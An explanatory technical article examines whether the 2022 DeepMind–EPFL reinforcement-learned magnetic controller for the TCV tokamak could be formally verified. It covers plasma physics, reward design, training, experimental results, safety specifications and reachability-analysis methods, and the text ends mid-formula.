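# Could the 2022 TCV reinforcement-learned plasma controller be formally verified?

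## The TCV experiment and its learned controller

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma, a gas of charged particles. Physicists build tokamaks to study nuclear fusion as a source of electric power. In February 2022, the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, published an experiment in which neural networks controlled the magnets of the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV). Each network read 92 magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. The networks learned the control law in a simulator through reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error.

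Formally verifying such a controller would mean proving mathematically that a stated property holds for a model of the network and the machine together, in every case within a stated range. Tests alone cannot establish this because they cover only some of those cases. Whether the verification tools of 2026 can do so depends on what kind of network it is, how it was trained and what it connects to.

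### Why an elongated plasma is unstable

Two sets of coils make most of the magnetic field, as Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*. The toroidal field coils and the large current flowing through the plasma together wind the field lines into helices around the ring, which confines the plasma. Poloidal field coils add an adjustable field that drives the plasma current and sets the plasma's position and shape. Magnetic control means choosing voltages for the adjustable coils, moment by moment. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, list the 19 circuits on TCV: two ohmic circuits, which drive the plasma current by induction, eight poloidal field coils on the inner side of the plasma, eight on the outer side, and one pair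 of windings inside the vessel for vertical control. TCV is small, with a vessel 1.50 m high and about half a metre wide, and a ring radius of 0.88 m.

Physicists like a plasma whose cross-section is taller than it is wide, because elongation improves confinement. The price is an instability. To stretch the plasma, coils above and below it carry current in the same direction as the plasma does, and parallel currents attract. At the midpoint the two pulls cancel. If the plasma drifts up a little, the upper coils pull harder than the lower ones and it drifts further. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, state the condition in terms of the vertical field B_z at distance R from the machine's axis. The plasma is vertically unstable when the decay index

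n = −(R / B_z) · ∂B_z/∂R

is negative.

The surrounding metal slows the plasma, whose own inertia is negligible. As the plasma moves, it induces currents in the vessel wall that push back on it, but electrical resistance gradually reduces these currents. The displacement therefore grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the plasma's shape and the surrounding conductors. Engineers compute this growth rate from a linearised model whose state consists of the currents in the coils, vessel and plasma. It is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the model's system matrix.

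Losing this race usually ends the discharge. On EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak that the Chinese company ENN operates, Xing and colleagues counted 95 disruptions (sudden losses of the plasma) in 251 discharges and attributed 77% of them to vertical displacement. That disruption rate is unusually high. The same paper cites a survey of JET, the large European tokamak, where better operating scenarios cut the rate from about 15% to below 4%.

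### How engineers control a plasma without learning

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022), which reported the TCV experiment, describes the conventional approach to plasma control, which has several separate parts. Before the discharge, engineers solve an inverse problem to find the coil currents that would hold the plasma they want, and they programme those currents. They then add PID-type feedback loops, which correct a voltage in proportion to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Separate loops control the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current, and the designer has to tune them so that they do not disturb one another.

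Controlling the plasma's shape requires its own outer loop. No sensor measures shape directly, so software infers it from magnetic signals. It searches for the solution that best fits the measurements in the Grad–Shafranov equation, which balances magnetic force against plasma pressure. According to Subbotin and colleagues, this reconstruction takes 1 to 2 ms per step, which is slow compared with the growth of a vertical instability. DIII-D, the American tokamak they worked on, therefore has a separate vertical loop that runs at 20 kHz on a simple weighted sum of probe signals.

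Another control layer converts shape errors into coil commands. Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, explain how MAST Upgrade in England does this. A virtual circuit is a combination of coil-current changes that, to first order, moves one shape parameter by a set amount and leaves the others alone. Engineers compute virtual circuits beforehand by linearising the plasma's response around a few reference equilibria, then assign each one to a phase of the discharge. A virtual circuit becomes less accurate as the plasma moves away from its reference equilibrium.

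This approach works, and most tokamaks use some version of it. Near a reference equilibrium, its components are also close to linear, so an engineer can analyse them with textbook methods. The drawback is the labour of designing new feedforward currents and gains, and often new estimators, for each new plasma shape.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward

Reinforcement learning puts a single function in place of the stack. At each time step an agent (here, the controller) receives an observation and returns an action. The environment (here, the simulated tokamak) moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

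r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. Degrave and colleagues set γ to 0.99. The usual measure of how far ahead such a policy optimises is 1/(1 − γ) steps. At 0.1 ms per step that comes to 10 ms, long compared with the vertical instability and short compared with a discharge of a second or more.

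On TCV the observation consists of the 92 measurements and the targets for that moment. The measurements are 34 readings from wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 from local field probes, 19 coil currents and one redundant difference between the two ohmic currents. The targets are the desired plasma boundary, given as 32 points along its outline, and the desired plasma current. They can also include the locations of X-points, where the poloidal field vanishes and the boundary crosses itself. The action is a list of 19 voltages.

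The designers built the reward from the same targets. For each objective they took the difference between the simulated value and the desired one and squeezed it into a quality score between 0 and 1. Then they merged the scores into one number, scaled so that a second of perfect control earns 100. The way of merging matters. One formula in this family, which Tracey and colleagues write out, is

SmoothMax = Σ wᵢ xᵢ e^(α xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ e^(α xᵢ)

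with scores xᵢ, importance weights wᵢ and a negative constant α. Take two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their plain average is 0.6. With α = −5 the formula gives about 0.33, close to the worse of the two, so a policy gains little by perfecting the current while it neglects the shape.

The team added some terms to the reward only after seeing what happened without them. When the reward covered only position and current, the trained controller made the plasma round, a good solution that nobody had specified and one that removes the vertical instability. In other runs the controller used neighbouring coils in place of an ohmic coil, which puts mechanical forces on the machine, so the team added a term to keep the two ohmic currents close together. TCV's power supplies can also stick at zero when a coil current changes sign under too small a voltage request, and the simulator did not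 model this well. The team therefore penalised currents near zero, and the resulting policy requests a large voltage to cross zero quickly.

### Training in simulation, then one handover

The learning algorithm was maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), an actor-critic method. Such methods train two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow a given action in a given situation (the Q-value). Training uses recorded experience to improve the critic's estimates, then adjusts the actor's weights to favour actions with higher estimates. MPO limits how much each update can change the policy.

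The training data came from FGE, EPFL's free-boundary plasma simulator, which computes how currents and plasma shape evolve under given coil voltages. FGE is slow by the standards of reinforcement learning, so Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies in parallel, all feeding one buffer of recorded data, while a single learner on a specialised chip updated the networks. Training usually took one to three days. In their tests on a basic plasma, far fewer copies gave similar performance with a moderate increase in training time.

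Each simulated episode began from an equilibrium that the team had reconstructed from an earlier TCV discharge, at the moment when the learned controller would take over. Episodes lasted at most one second, or 10,000 control steps, and ended early with a large negative reward if the simulation hit a termination condition such as a coil-current limit. Some of these conditions kept the policy out of regions where the team knew the simulator was unreliable.

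A policy that exploits one exact simulated plasma would fail on a real one, whose properties nobody knows precisely, so the team randomised the simulation. At the start of every episode, the program drew new values, within ranges taken from experimental data, for the plasma's electrical resistance, its normalised pressure, and the safety factor at its centre, which governs how sharply the current peaks there. The values stayed fixed for the episode, and the policy did not receive them as inputs, so training favoured weights that worked across the whole range. The simulator also added sensor noise, delays in sensors and power supplies, and a voltage offset that changed from one episode to the next. This makes the policy robust in a statistical sense, over the values sampled in training, but a proof would have to cover every value in the range.

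On TCV, a conventional controller forms the plasma and holds it in place. At a preset time, called the handover, the learned policy takes control of all 19 coils. In the main demonstration, the handover came 0.0872 s into the discharge. The policy sampled its actions from a probability distribution during training so that it would explore, but on TCV the team used only the mean of that distribution, which makes the controller deterministic. The team did not retune the weights after training.

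### The critic, and why a proof can leave it out

The actor network has to finish its calculation within 50 microseconds, so it is a small feedforward network with 266,280 parameters. The critic network never runs on the machine, so it had no such limit. It has a memory and 718,337 parameters, about 2.7 times as many as the actor.

The critic's inputs are the observation and the last commanded action, which first passes through a hyperbolic tangent. These inputs go into a 256-unit long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, a recurrent layer that carries an internal state from one time step to the next. The critic then joins the LSTM's output to the original inputs and passes the result through two dense layers of 256 units each. A final linear layer outputs the Q-value.

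Degrave and colleagues tested whether the critic's size or its memory helps by replacing it with feedforward networks on the task of the main demonstration. A network with 266,497 parameters, about the actor's own size, led to a notably worse policy than the recurrent critic did. Doubling the layer width raised the count to 926,209, and doubling it again raised it to 3,425,281, nearly five times as many as the recurrent critic has, but both larger networks still led to worse policies. The comparison covers one task, but the result is hard to explain by size. Degrave and colleagues attribute it to missing information, because a single set of measurements does not determine the state of the plasma, the vessel currents and the delayed signals, whereas a sequence of measurements provides much more information about them.

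Later work on DIII-D supports the same conclusion with a different design. Subbotin and colleagues used a critic without memory but gave it data that only a simulator can supply, such as noise-free signals, the exact plasma boundary and rates of change. Training was about twice as fast and reached a higher reward than without the extra data. When Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) removed such data from their critic in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, the average reward fell from 0.415 to 0.375. In all of these designs, the critic uses information about a hidden state that the actor does not have.

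Verification does not need to cover the training apparatus. The program that ran on TCV contains the actor's weights, minus the outputs used only for exploration, and a table of targets. The critic and the reward function are not used during a discharge. A bad critic can produce a bad actor, but a proof would concern the final weights, so its validity would not depend on how they were trained.

Keeping the LSTM out of the control loop makes verification easier, partly because there are fewer parameters but mainly because the actor has no memory. Its output depends only on the measurements and targets it receives at that step. With the LSTM in the loop, a proof would also have had to track the network's internal state, 512 numbers for a layer of this width, as it evolved alongside the currents in the machine. Degrave and colleagues mention recurrent policies as a possible next step, because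 the feedforward ones left small constant errors in some quantities.

### Results on the machine

The main demonstration covered the phases of a full discharge. After the handover, the controller held the plasma current at −110 kA (the sign gives the direction), raised it to −150 kA, stretched the plasma from an elongation of 1.24 to 1.44 and moved it vertically by 10 cm. It then "diverted" the plasma, meaning that an X-point rather than the wall defined the boundary, before undoing the changes and ramping the current down. The team had set tolerances of 5 kA for the current and 2 cm for the shape. Between 0.1 and 1.0 s, the root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm.

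Other discharges went after harder plasmas, each with a policy trained for it.

| Plasma | Current error | Shape error | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demonstration | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm | Growth rate of 150 per second at elongation 1.44 |
| Elongation 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm | Elongation error 0.018; growth rate above 1,400 per second |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with beam heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm | Normalised pressure rose to 1.12 |
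| Negative triangularity, −0.8 | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm | Triangularity error 0.070 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm | X-points moved from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm, with an error of 3.7 cm |

ITER is the large international tokamak under construction in France. A plasma with negative triangularity has a cross-section shaped like a backwards D and has good confinement. A snowflake plasma has two X-points close together and spreads the exhaust over several spots on the wall.

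The discharge at elongation 1.9 is the hardest case for a proof. An uncontrolled displacement there grows at a rate of 1,400 per second, or about 15% between one command and the next. The team computed this growth rate by linearising the simulator around the reconstructed plasma, rather than measuring it directly, so any error in the simulator affects it.

The team also produced "droplets", two separate plasmas in the vessel at the same time, and held them for the full 200 ms control window while raising the current in each. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could probably stabilise droplets too, but only after a lot of design work. The learned approach needed a different starting state in the simulator and a new reward.

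Shots 70599 and 70600 used the same policy, with identical weights and targets. From the handover until 0.65 s, when the heating beam came on in shot 70600, the two plasmas evolved similarly in current, elongation, triangularity and boundary. Because the controller is deterministic, any difference between the two has to come from the machine and its sensors. Two shots are weak evidence of repeatability, but they allow a cleaner comparison than discharges with different policies would.

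The shape errors come from a reconstruction made after the discharge, which typically matches the visible plasma edge to about 1 cm, so an error of 0.75 cm is about as small as the method can resolve. The errors are also averaged over time and over 32 boundary points, which can hide a short excursion, whereas a safety proof must cover the worst moment. Degrave and colleagues did not promise protection against disruptions, and they listed an analysis of the controller's robustness, through its nonlinear dynamics, as future work.

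### Learned magnetic control since 2022

Tracey and colleagues, largely the same group, made the upgrade. They reshaped the reward, split long training episodes into chunks that start from different points of the discharge, and began some training runs from existing policies. In simulation, the shape error fell by up to 65% and the time to learn a new task fell by a factor of three or more, with 1,000 parallel simulators instead of 5,000. New discharges on TCV confirmed the simulated gains. To remove the constant errors, they also gave the policy explicit error signals and the running integral of the error. An integral is a form of memory, so proving something about such a controller would require tracking one more quantity for each integral it uses.

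A learned controller for the DIII-D tokamak followed in 2025. Subbotin and colleagues trained an actor with 132 inputs, 256 hidden units and 18 outputs, or about 39,000 parameters, a seventh as many as the TCV actor. It ran at 4 kHz and took over partway through the discharge. In one discharge the operators switched off the separate 20 kHz vertical loop at three seconds, and control quality did not change. Over eleven discharges, the best controller usually kept the boundary's average distance from its target within 1.2 cm. Because it is smaller, this controller might be a good one to verify first.

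In May 2026 Sorokin and colleagues reported a more flexible policy for the same machine. It can follow moving shape targets and tolerate missing sensors, because training switched off a random 30% or so of the magnetic sensors in each episode. On DIII-D it ran with 33 of 114 sensors disabled and carried out two shape manoeuvres with boundary errors of 2.6 to 3.4 cm. The conventional controller was still more accurate where the two could be compared directly. In a simulator independent of the one used for training, the conventional controller held one shape with an error of 1.87 cm, compared with 4.50 cm for the learned policy. In one discharge on the real machine, the learned policy's X-point was 6.9 cm from its target, compared with 2.8 cm in that simulator. The researchers suspect a systematic offset in the raw magnetic signals, which the conventional reconstruction is calibrated to correct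 but the learned policy is not. Even a valid proof would have missed this discrepancy if it assumed that the real sensors behaved like the simulated ones.

In August 2026, Amorisco and colleagues named three tokamaks on which reinforcement learning has controlled plasmas: TCV, DIII-D and HL-3 in China. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes the HL-3 work, which replaces the physics simulator with a model learned from the machine's own data. A successor method, described in *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), was tested only in a simulator of HL-3.

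EXL-50U joined the list that same month, for vertical position only. Xing and colleagues let a learned policy take over in more than ten discharges, and it kept the plasma stable in every control window. In the seven discharges they analysed closely, the typical error was 1 to 5 mm, about the same as with the PID controller, and the learned policy used less coil voltage each time. Each scored window lasted only 100 ms. In one discharge the policy kept control while the plasma current ramped down, and its performance visibly deteriorated because the plant no longer matched the model used in training.

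The French tokamak WEST has not got that far. *Magnetic control of WEST plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* reports a controller trained on the NICE simulator. In *Deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on WEST*, Kerboua-Benlarbi (2023) named routine operation as a future aim, and WEST is not on the August 2026 list. For EAST, in China, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) presents a controller for planning discharges offline. That controller has not run the machine.

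Some groups now keep the conventional controller and put a network inside it. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) uses a network on TCV to turn a requested shape into coil currents, which ordinary current controllers then track. On MAST Upgrade, Amorisco and colleagues use networks to recompute the virtual circuits every 5 to 5.6 ms, while the existing shape controller still runs at 10 kHz with its old gains and machine protection. These groups keep the old structure because operators understand it and because retraining a fully learned controller for each new scenario takes substantial resources. This also leaves less to prove, since the network supplies only one matrix in an otherwise familiar controller.

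## What a proof about this controller would have to state

In formal verification, a computer usually does most of the proving, but people have to state the property first. To prove that "the controller is safe", they must specify which plasmas and sensor errors the claim covers, what counts as harm, and how long the controller must avoid it.

A verification method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false of the model. A sound tool may still fail to prove a true property, for example by returning "unknown" for a controller that is in fact safe. Proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but TCV's control computer rounds its results, and Degrave and colleagues note that its processor architecture differs from that of the training hardware. A strict proof about the deployed program would also have to bound the rounding error.

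### Claims about the network and claims about the loop

An open-loop claim concerns the network alone. A TCV example is "no input in this range produces a voltage above V". In symbols, with π for the policy network and Y for a set of inputs (measurements and targets together), it reads

for every y ∈ Y and every coil i = 1, …, 19: |πᵢ(y)| ≤ V.

This statement leaves out the plasma, whereas a closed-loop claim, such as "the plasma never touches the wall", concerns how the network and the plant affect each other. Each voltage changes the currents, the currents change the next measurements, and a small error can grow with each pass around the loop.

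Proving an open-loop claim does not prove the closed-loop one. A network that always outputs zero volts respects every voltage limit but would quickly lose a strongly elongated plasma. *Praxist* (2026) includes a baseline almost as passive, which replays the scenario's nominal voltages without feedback in a simulated control task modelled on MAST Upgrade. In that simulator, an uncontrolled plasma runs away vertically at about the rates measured on the real machine. A closed loop can also be safe even if the network would output absurd voltages for measurements that never occur. Open-loop bounds are still useful because a closed-loop proof requires bounds on what the network can output at each step.

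### The closed-loop claim in symbols

Let x(t) be the plant state at time t after the handover, with the policy network setting the voltages. The claim for TCV then has the form

for every x₀ ∈ X₀, p ∈ P, w ∈ W and t ∈ [0, T]: (x(t), p) ∈ S(t).

X₀ is the set of possible states at handover, P the range of the uncertain plasma parameters, and W the set of disturbances, such as sensor noise and power-supply errors. S(t) is the safe set at time t, and T is the time horizon. The parameters appear beside the state at the end of the claim because the same currents can produce different plasma shapes at different pressures. The claim is false if any combination of x₀, p and w takes the system out of the safe set, even briefly.

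The 2022 paper does not supply X₀, the set of starting states that a proof would have to cover. For the single-plasma tasks, training episodes began from an equilibrium reconstructed from an earlier discharge. A proof for that state alone would not cover the next discharge, whose state at handover will differ slightly. The droplet task came closer to supplying a set, because the team drew the initial ohmic coil currents from a uniform distribution. For the main demonstration, a verifier could collect handover states from past discharges and widen the set to allow for reconstruction error. The set would also need a range for the currents in the vessel wall, which are not among the 92 measurements.

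**Plasma parameters.** Here the training set-up translates almost directly. The team drew the three randomised parameters (resistance R, normalised pressure β and central safety factor q) independently from log-uniform distributions. Such a distribution has hard endpoints, so the ranges form a box:

P = [R_min, R_max] × [β_min, β_max] × [q_min, q_max].

The claim would have to hold throughout the box, regardless of how often training sampled each part. The box also covers only constant conditions, because each simulated episode kept its three values fixed. In the heated TCV discharge, the pressure rose while the policy was in control. To cover that rise, the claim would have to let p vary with time inside the box, which allows many more behaviours and makes the proof harder.

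A proof would have to state bounds on the disturbances. The delays and voltage offsets in the simulator's power-supply model are easy to bound. Sensor noise is harder because the simulator draws it from a Gaussian distribution, which has no largest value, so a verifier would have to choose a cut-off. One second of control involves 91 readings at each of 10,000 steps, or 910,000 noise values. If these are independent, at least one exceeds five standard deviations in about 40% of runs, and at least one exceeds six in about one run in 560. The verifier can use the six-deviation cut-off and state the small probability that noise exceeds it, or choose a wider cut-off and prove the result over a larger range of noise.

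*Burn and density control in uncertain tokamak models with prescribed error bounds* (Berger, 2026) states such assumptions in full for a different tokamak control problem. Its controller, which is not learned, adjusts heating and fuelling to hold a plasma's stored energy and density within set bands, in a model with five state variables. The theorem allows any bounded energy bursts, and particle sources that are non-negative and change at a bounded rate. When the actuators reach their limits, the controller shifts its targets, and the proved error bounds apply around the shifted targets. The proof also assumes that these shifts stay within limits fixed in advance.

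A proof would have to state how long a period it covers. Training episodes ran for at most 10,000 control steps, but Tracey and colleagues report that TCV experiments last one to two seconds, so a proof about a whole two-second discharge might have to cover 20,000 steps. It must also cover the time between commands. The simulator takes five smaller steps for each command and checks its termination conditions at each of them.

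The claim would also have to include the table of targets, because the network receives it as input. Tracey and colleagues gave a trained policy new targets in simulation without retraining it. Raising the target current by 20 kA increased the current error from 0.5 to 5.7 kA, and moving the target shape down by 10 cm increased the shape error from 0.67 to 3.4 cm. A proof for one discharge programme therefore would not apply to another that uses the same weights.

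### Termination conditions as safe sets

S(t) can readily be drawn from the conditions that stop a training episode, since the designers had already decided that the plasma should avoid them. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) gives three examples: a current exceeds its limit, the plasma is too far from its target, or the simulator's solver fails to converge. Degrave and colleagues also mention a limit on the safety factor at the plasma's edge. The simulated task in *Praxist* has a similar list, and also stops if the plasma loses its current or touches the wall.

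The tolerances of 5 kA and 2 cm can go into the same set. Degrave and colleagues call them "a reasonable aim", and add that requirements depend on the experiment. As a property to prove, the aim becomes

|I_p(t) − I_target(t)| ≤ 5 kA, and dist(q_j(t), boundary) ≤ 2 cm for j = 1, …, 32,

where I_p is the plasma current and the q_j are the target points on the outline. The claim would need a short settling period after the handover. Degrave and colleagues began scoring the main demonstration about 13 ms after it. The distances run from the target points to the boundary, so a bulge between two target points could escape notice.

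These conditions differ greatly in how hard they are to express.

| Condition | What decides it | Mathematical form |
|---|---|---|
| Coil current within its limit | One coil current | Simple limit on a state variable |
| Plasma current within 5 kA of target | The plasma current | Simple limit that moves with the target |
| Plasma close enough to its target position | All currents and the plasma parameters | Nonlinear |
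| Edge safety factor within its limit | The whole equilibrium | Nonlinear |
| Boundary within 2 cm of the target points | The whole equilibrium | Nonlinear, and can change abruptly |
| Solver converges | The numerical method | Not a property of the plasma |

The simple limits cut the state space with flat surfaces, which verification tools handle well. For the shape, Wang and colleagues write out a chain of functions. Currents I and plasma parameters θ determine the magnetic flux through the Grad–Shafranov equation, ψ = F(I, θ), and the flux determines the shape, s = G(ψ). A limit on shape is therefore a limit on G(F(I, θ)), and F has no simple formula, so a computer has to solve for it. Wang and colleagues also point out that the equation can have more than one solution, although in practice people assume it has only one. A proof would have to state that assumption or cover every solution.

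The claim cannot include solver failure directly, because the solver may fail either because no equilibrium exists, which would be a real loss of the plasma, or only because it started from a poor guess. A verifier would replace this condition with one about the plasma, for instance that an equilibrium exists and stays within certain bounds.

Even the wall condition would have to change with the phase of the discharge. DeepMind (2022) informally described the aim as a plasma that never touches the vessel walls, since contact loses heat and may do damage. Taken literally, this was false from the start of the main demonstration, which intentionally began with a "limited" plasma, whose boundary was set by contact with the wall. While the plasma is limited, a usable condition would let it touch the wall only near the intended point. Once the plasma is diverted, the condition would require its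 boundary to keep a stated distance from the wall.

Termination conditions kept training away from regions where the simulator is unreliable. If S(t) excludes those regions too, a proof that the state stays in S(t) also shows that the state stays where the designers trust the model.

### Why the reward is not a specification

The reward also describes what the designers wanted and already exists as code, but it measures a policy's overall performance, while a specification has to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour at every moment. A perfect second earns 100 points, and each step is worth 0.01. A policy that was perfect except for 5 ms at zero would therefore score 99.5, provided it triggered no termination. That is higher than the 98.5 scored in simulation by a policy that Tracey and colleagues trained for the main demonstration's task. Yet in 5 ms, an uncontrolled displacement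 growing exponentially at 1,400 per second becomes about 1,100 times larger.

The reward doesn't specify a tolerance either. In the default reward for one simple task, a shape error of 0.5 cm or less received the full score of 1, and an error of 5 cm scored 0.1. On the logistic curve joining these points, a 2 cm error scores about 0.55. Tracey and colleagues also tried a stricter version, with the full score only at zero error and 0.1 at 2.5 cm, where a 2 cm error scores about 0.17. The designers chose these numbers to help the policy learn. On a harder task, using a stricter reward from the beginning made the policy worse, because early attempts scored too low to show which changes were improvements.

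A controller can be accurate without being safe, as one TCV discharge shows. Tracey and colleagues adjusted the reward to improve X-point accuracy in a snowflake plasma, and the typical error on the machine fell to 1.74 cm, from 3.66 cm in the comparable discharge in the 2022 paper. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before control was lost. Vertical oscillations grew, the boundary kept switching between the two X-points, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 s after the handover.

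### What the designers promise, and what others have checked

Degrave and colleagues trained the controllers to avoid simulated conditions that correspond to disruptions, but write that the controllers are "not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a tokamak that cannot tolerate some kinds of disruption, they recommend a separate protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller. In slides from November 2023, they called the learned controller a "black-box agent" and warned against treating simulated results as truth.

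In the TCV paper, Degrave and colleagues (2022) left robustness analysis to future work and cited three papers on it. Wigbers and Riedmiller (1997) proposed a method for analysing a type of neural controller; Riedmiller also co-wrote the TCV paper. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) worked on reinforcement learning with stability guarantees. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2021) worked on using a predictive model to certify the safety of learning-based control. The last two methods build safety into how a controller learns or runs, so applying them could require changing the TCV controller as well as analysing it.

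Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no formal closed-loop analysis of this controller or any other learned tokamak controller. One may exist elsewhere, but recent work also suggests that none does. Berger writes that learning-based controllers "lack a priori guarantees". Xing and colleagues tested a fixed policy on four reconstructed plants and then on EXL-50U, which checks individual cases rather than a whole range. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) comes closer to a safety specification because it requires the safety factor near the plasma's edge to stay above a bound at all times, but its evidence is only that a simulated controller met the bound on every test trajectory.

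The closest formal work concerns a network that models the plasma and does not control it. In *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, Rizqan, Hole and Gretton (2025) used Marabou to check a small network that predicts magnetic flux from a position and a plasma shape. Marabou searches for inputs that violate a stated property and can prove that none exist. The property they tested was that the predicted flux is more extreme near the magnetic axis, the centre of the nested flux surfaces, than anywhere else. Marabou found no counterexample for elongations from 1 to 3, the range used in training, but found several between 4.0 and 4.5.

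This result is open-loop and holds only for the exact queries tested. Those queries fixed the other shape parameters, and the search zones listed in the paper leave out a thin strip just below the expected position of the axis. Rounding slightly changed the network's outputs when Rizqan and colleagues converted it for Marabou, so they loosened the flux bounds by 0.001 in some queries.

### From the model to the machine

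A proof is always about the model. It carries over to TCV only if, for everything the real plant can do, some choice of x₀ in X₀, p in P and w in W makes the model do the same. No verification tool can establish this. Experiments can show that the bounds X₀, P and W are too narrow, but they cannot prove that the bounds are wide enough, however many discharges are run.

TCV may already have come close to one of these bounds. Tracey and colleagues compared two policies on a simple task of holding a shape. The policy trained with the reshaped reward had a smaller error in simulation (0.18 cm against 0.35 cm) but a larger one on the machine (0.86 cm against 0.70 cm). They suggest this happened because the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range and the effect built up during the discharge. If the resistivity had gone past that edge, a proof over the training range would not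 have applied to the discharge.

Widening the ranges does not help when the form of the model is wrong. For example, no delay or constant offset reproduces the way TCV's power supplies stick at zero. A verifier could add sticking to W as a disturbance, or exclude from S(t) the combinations of low current and low voltage that cause it. More generally, adding an unexplained error term to the model's equations makes the model more likely to cover the real machine. But the controller must then be safe against every error the term allows, including many that TCV would never produce, and if the term is too large the claim becomes false.

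## How closed-loop verification tools work and what they have handled

Reachability analysis covers every case in a closed-loop claim by computing with sets of states instead of single states. The exact reachable set usually cannot be computed when a neural network controls a nonlinear plant, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the claim is true of the model.

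### One control step for a whole set of states

Suppose a tool has a set X̂ₖ that contains every state the loop can be in at control step k. To compute the next set, X̂ₖ₊₁, it does four things.

1. It bounds the network's output. For all the states in X̂ₖ together, it finds a set that contains every command the network could give, usually by linear relaxation.
2. It holds the command. Under sample-and-hold control the command stays constant until the next step, so the tool adds it to the plant state as extra variables whose rate of change is zero.
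3. It encloses the plant's motion over the control interval, which gives a "tube" containing every trajectory from X̂ₖ under those commands. It checks the tube against the unsafe states.
4. It takes the end of the tube as X̂ₖ₊₁ and starts again.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, write out this cycle as the core of their tool, DiffReach. Most of the mathematics goes into enclosing the motion. If the plant obeys ẋ = f(x, u), a trajectory from x₀ satisfies

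x(τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ f(x(s), u) ds.

The tool starts with a polynomial approximation of x(τ), adds an error margin to form an enclosure, and substitutes that enclosure into the right-hand side. If the resulting enclosure lies inside the original one, the original contains the true solution. Otherwise, the tool widens the margin and repeats the check. DiffReach applies this procedure over successive steps much shorter than the control period, so the tube also covers the time between commands, as the TCV claim requires.

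Some methods skip the differential equation and work in discrete time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the simplest version, which treats the network and a one-step formula for the plant as a single function, bounds its output over the set X̂ₖ, and repeats this for each step. The resulting proof applies only to the formula. To extend it to the continuous plant, a tool must also bound the formula's error at each step and enclose the motion between steps.

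Either way, soundness follows by induction, because the starting set contains every starting state and each cycle keeps every reachable state inside the computed set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calls the two possible verdicts PROVEN and UNKNOWN. A safe loop can end in UNKNOWN if its over-approximation grows too large, so many tools also run simulations to look for a real violation.

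A tool can easily fail on a good controller. Take a plant with one state, ẋ = x + u, and a controller that sets u = −2x every 0.1 s and holds it. Solving the equation over one control period gives

x′ ≈ 1.105 x + 0.105 u.

Let x start anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. On every real trajectory u equals −2x, so x′ is about 0.895x and the width of the set shrinks from 0.2 to 0.179. Suppose the tool instead stores two separate ranges, 0.9 to 1.1 for x and −2.2 to −1.8 for u. Its calculation then includes x = 1.1 together with u = −1.8, a pair that never occurs. The new range for x runs from 0.76 to 1.03, and its width has grown to 0.26. After ten control steps the true width is 0.07, but the computed width is 3.1.

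### Ways of storing a set

The ranges in this example are intervals. A box is one interval per variable, so it needs only two numbers for each variable, and computers handle boxes very quickly. But a box cannot represent that a large x always comes with a strongly negative u.

A zonotope can express this. It consists of a centre c and a list of directions gᵢ, called generators:

{ c + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m : every αᵢ between −1 and 1 }.

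In the example, one shared factor α describes both variables, with x = 1 + 0.1α and u = −2 − 0.2α. Substituting these into the formula for x′ gives 0.895 + 0.0895α, which is exactly the true set. Zonotopes pass through any linear map without error. A real network is not linear, so the tool has to add a new generator for the relaxation error at each step. It also occasionally merges generators to limit their number, which enlarges the set further.

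Boxes have another weakness when the dynamics rotate a set. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the square's area. If a tool turned and re-boxed the set this way ten times, the area would grow by a factor of 1,024, although the true set would only have turned. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, suspect it is why their box-based tool, CLIPPER, did worse than the zonotope-based CORA on vehicles that turn as they drive.

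Polynomial zonotopes can also bend. They have the form

{ c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ hⱼ : every α and β between −1 and 1 },

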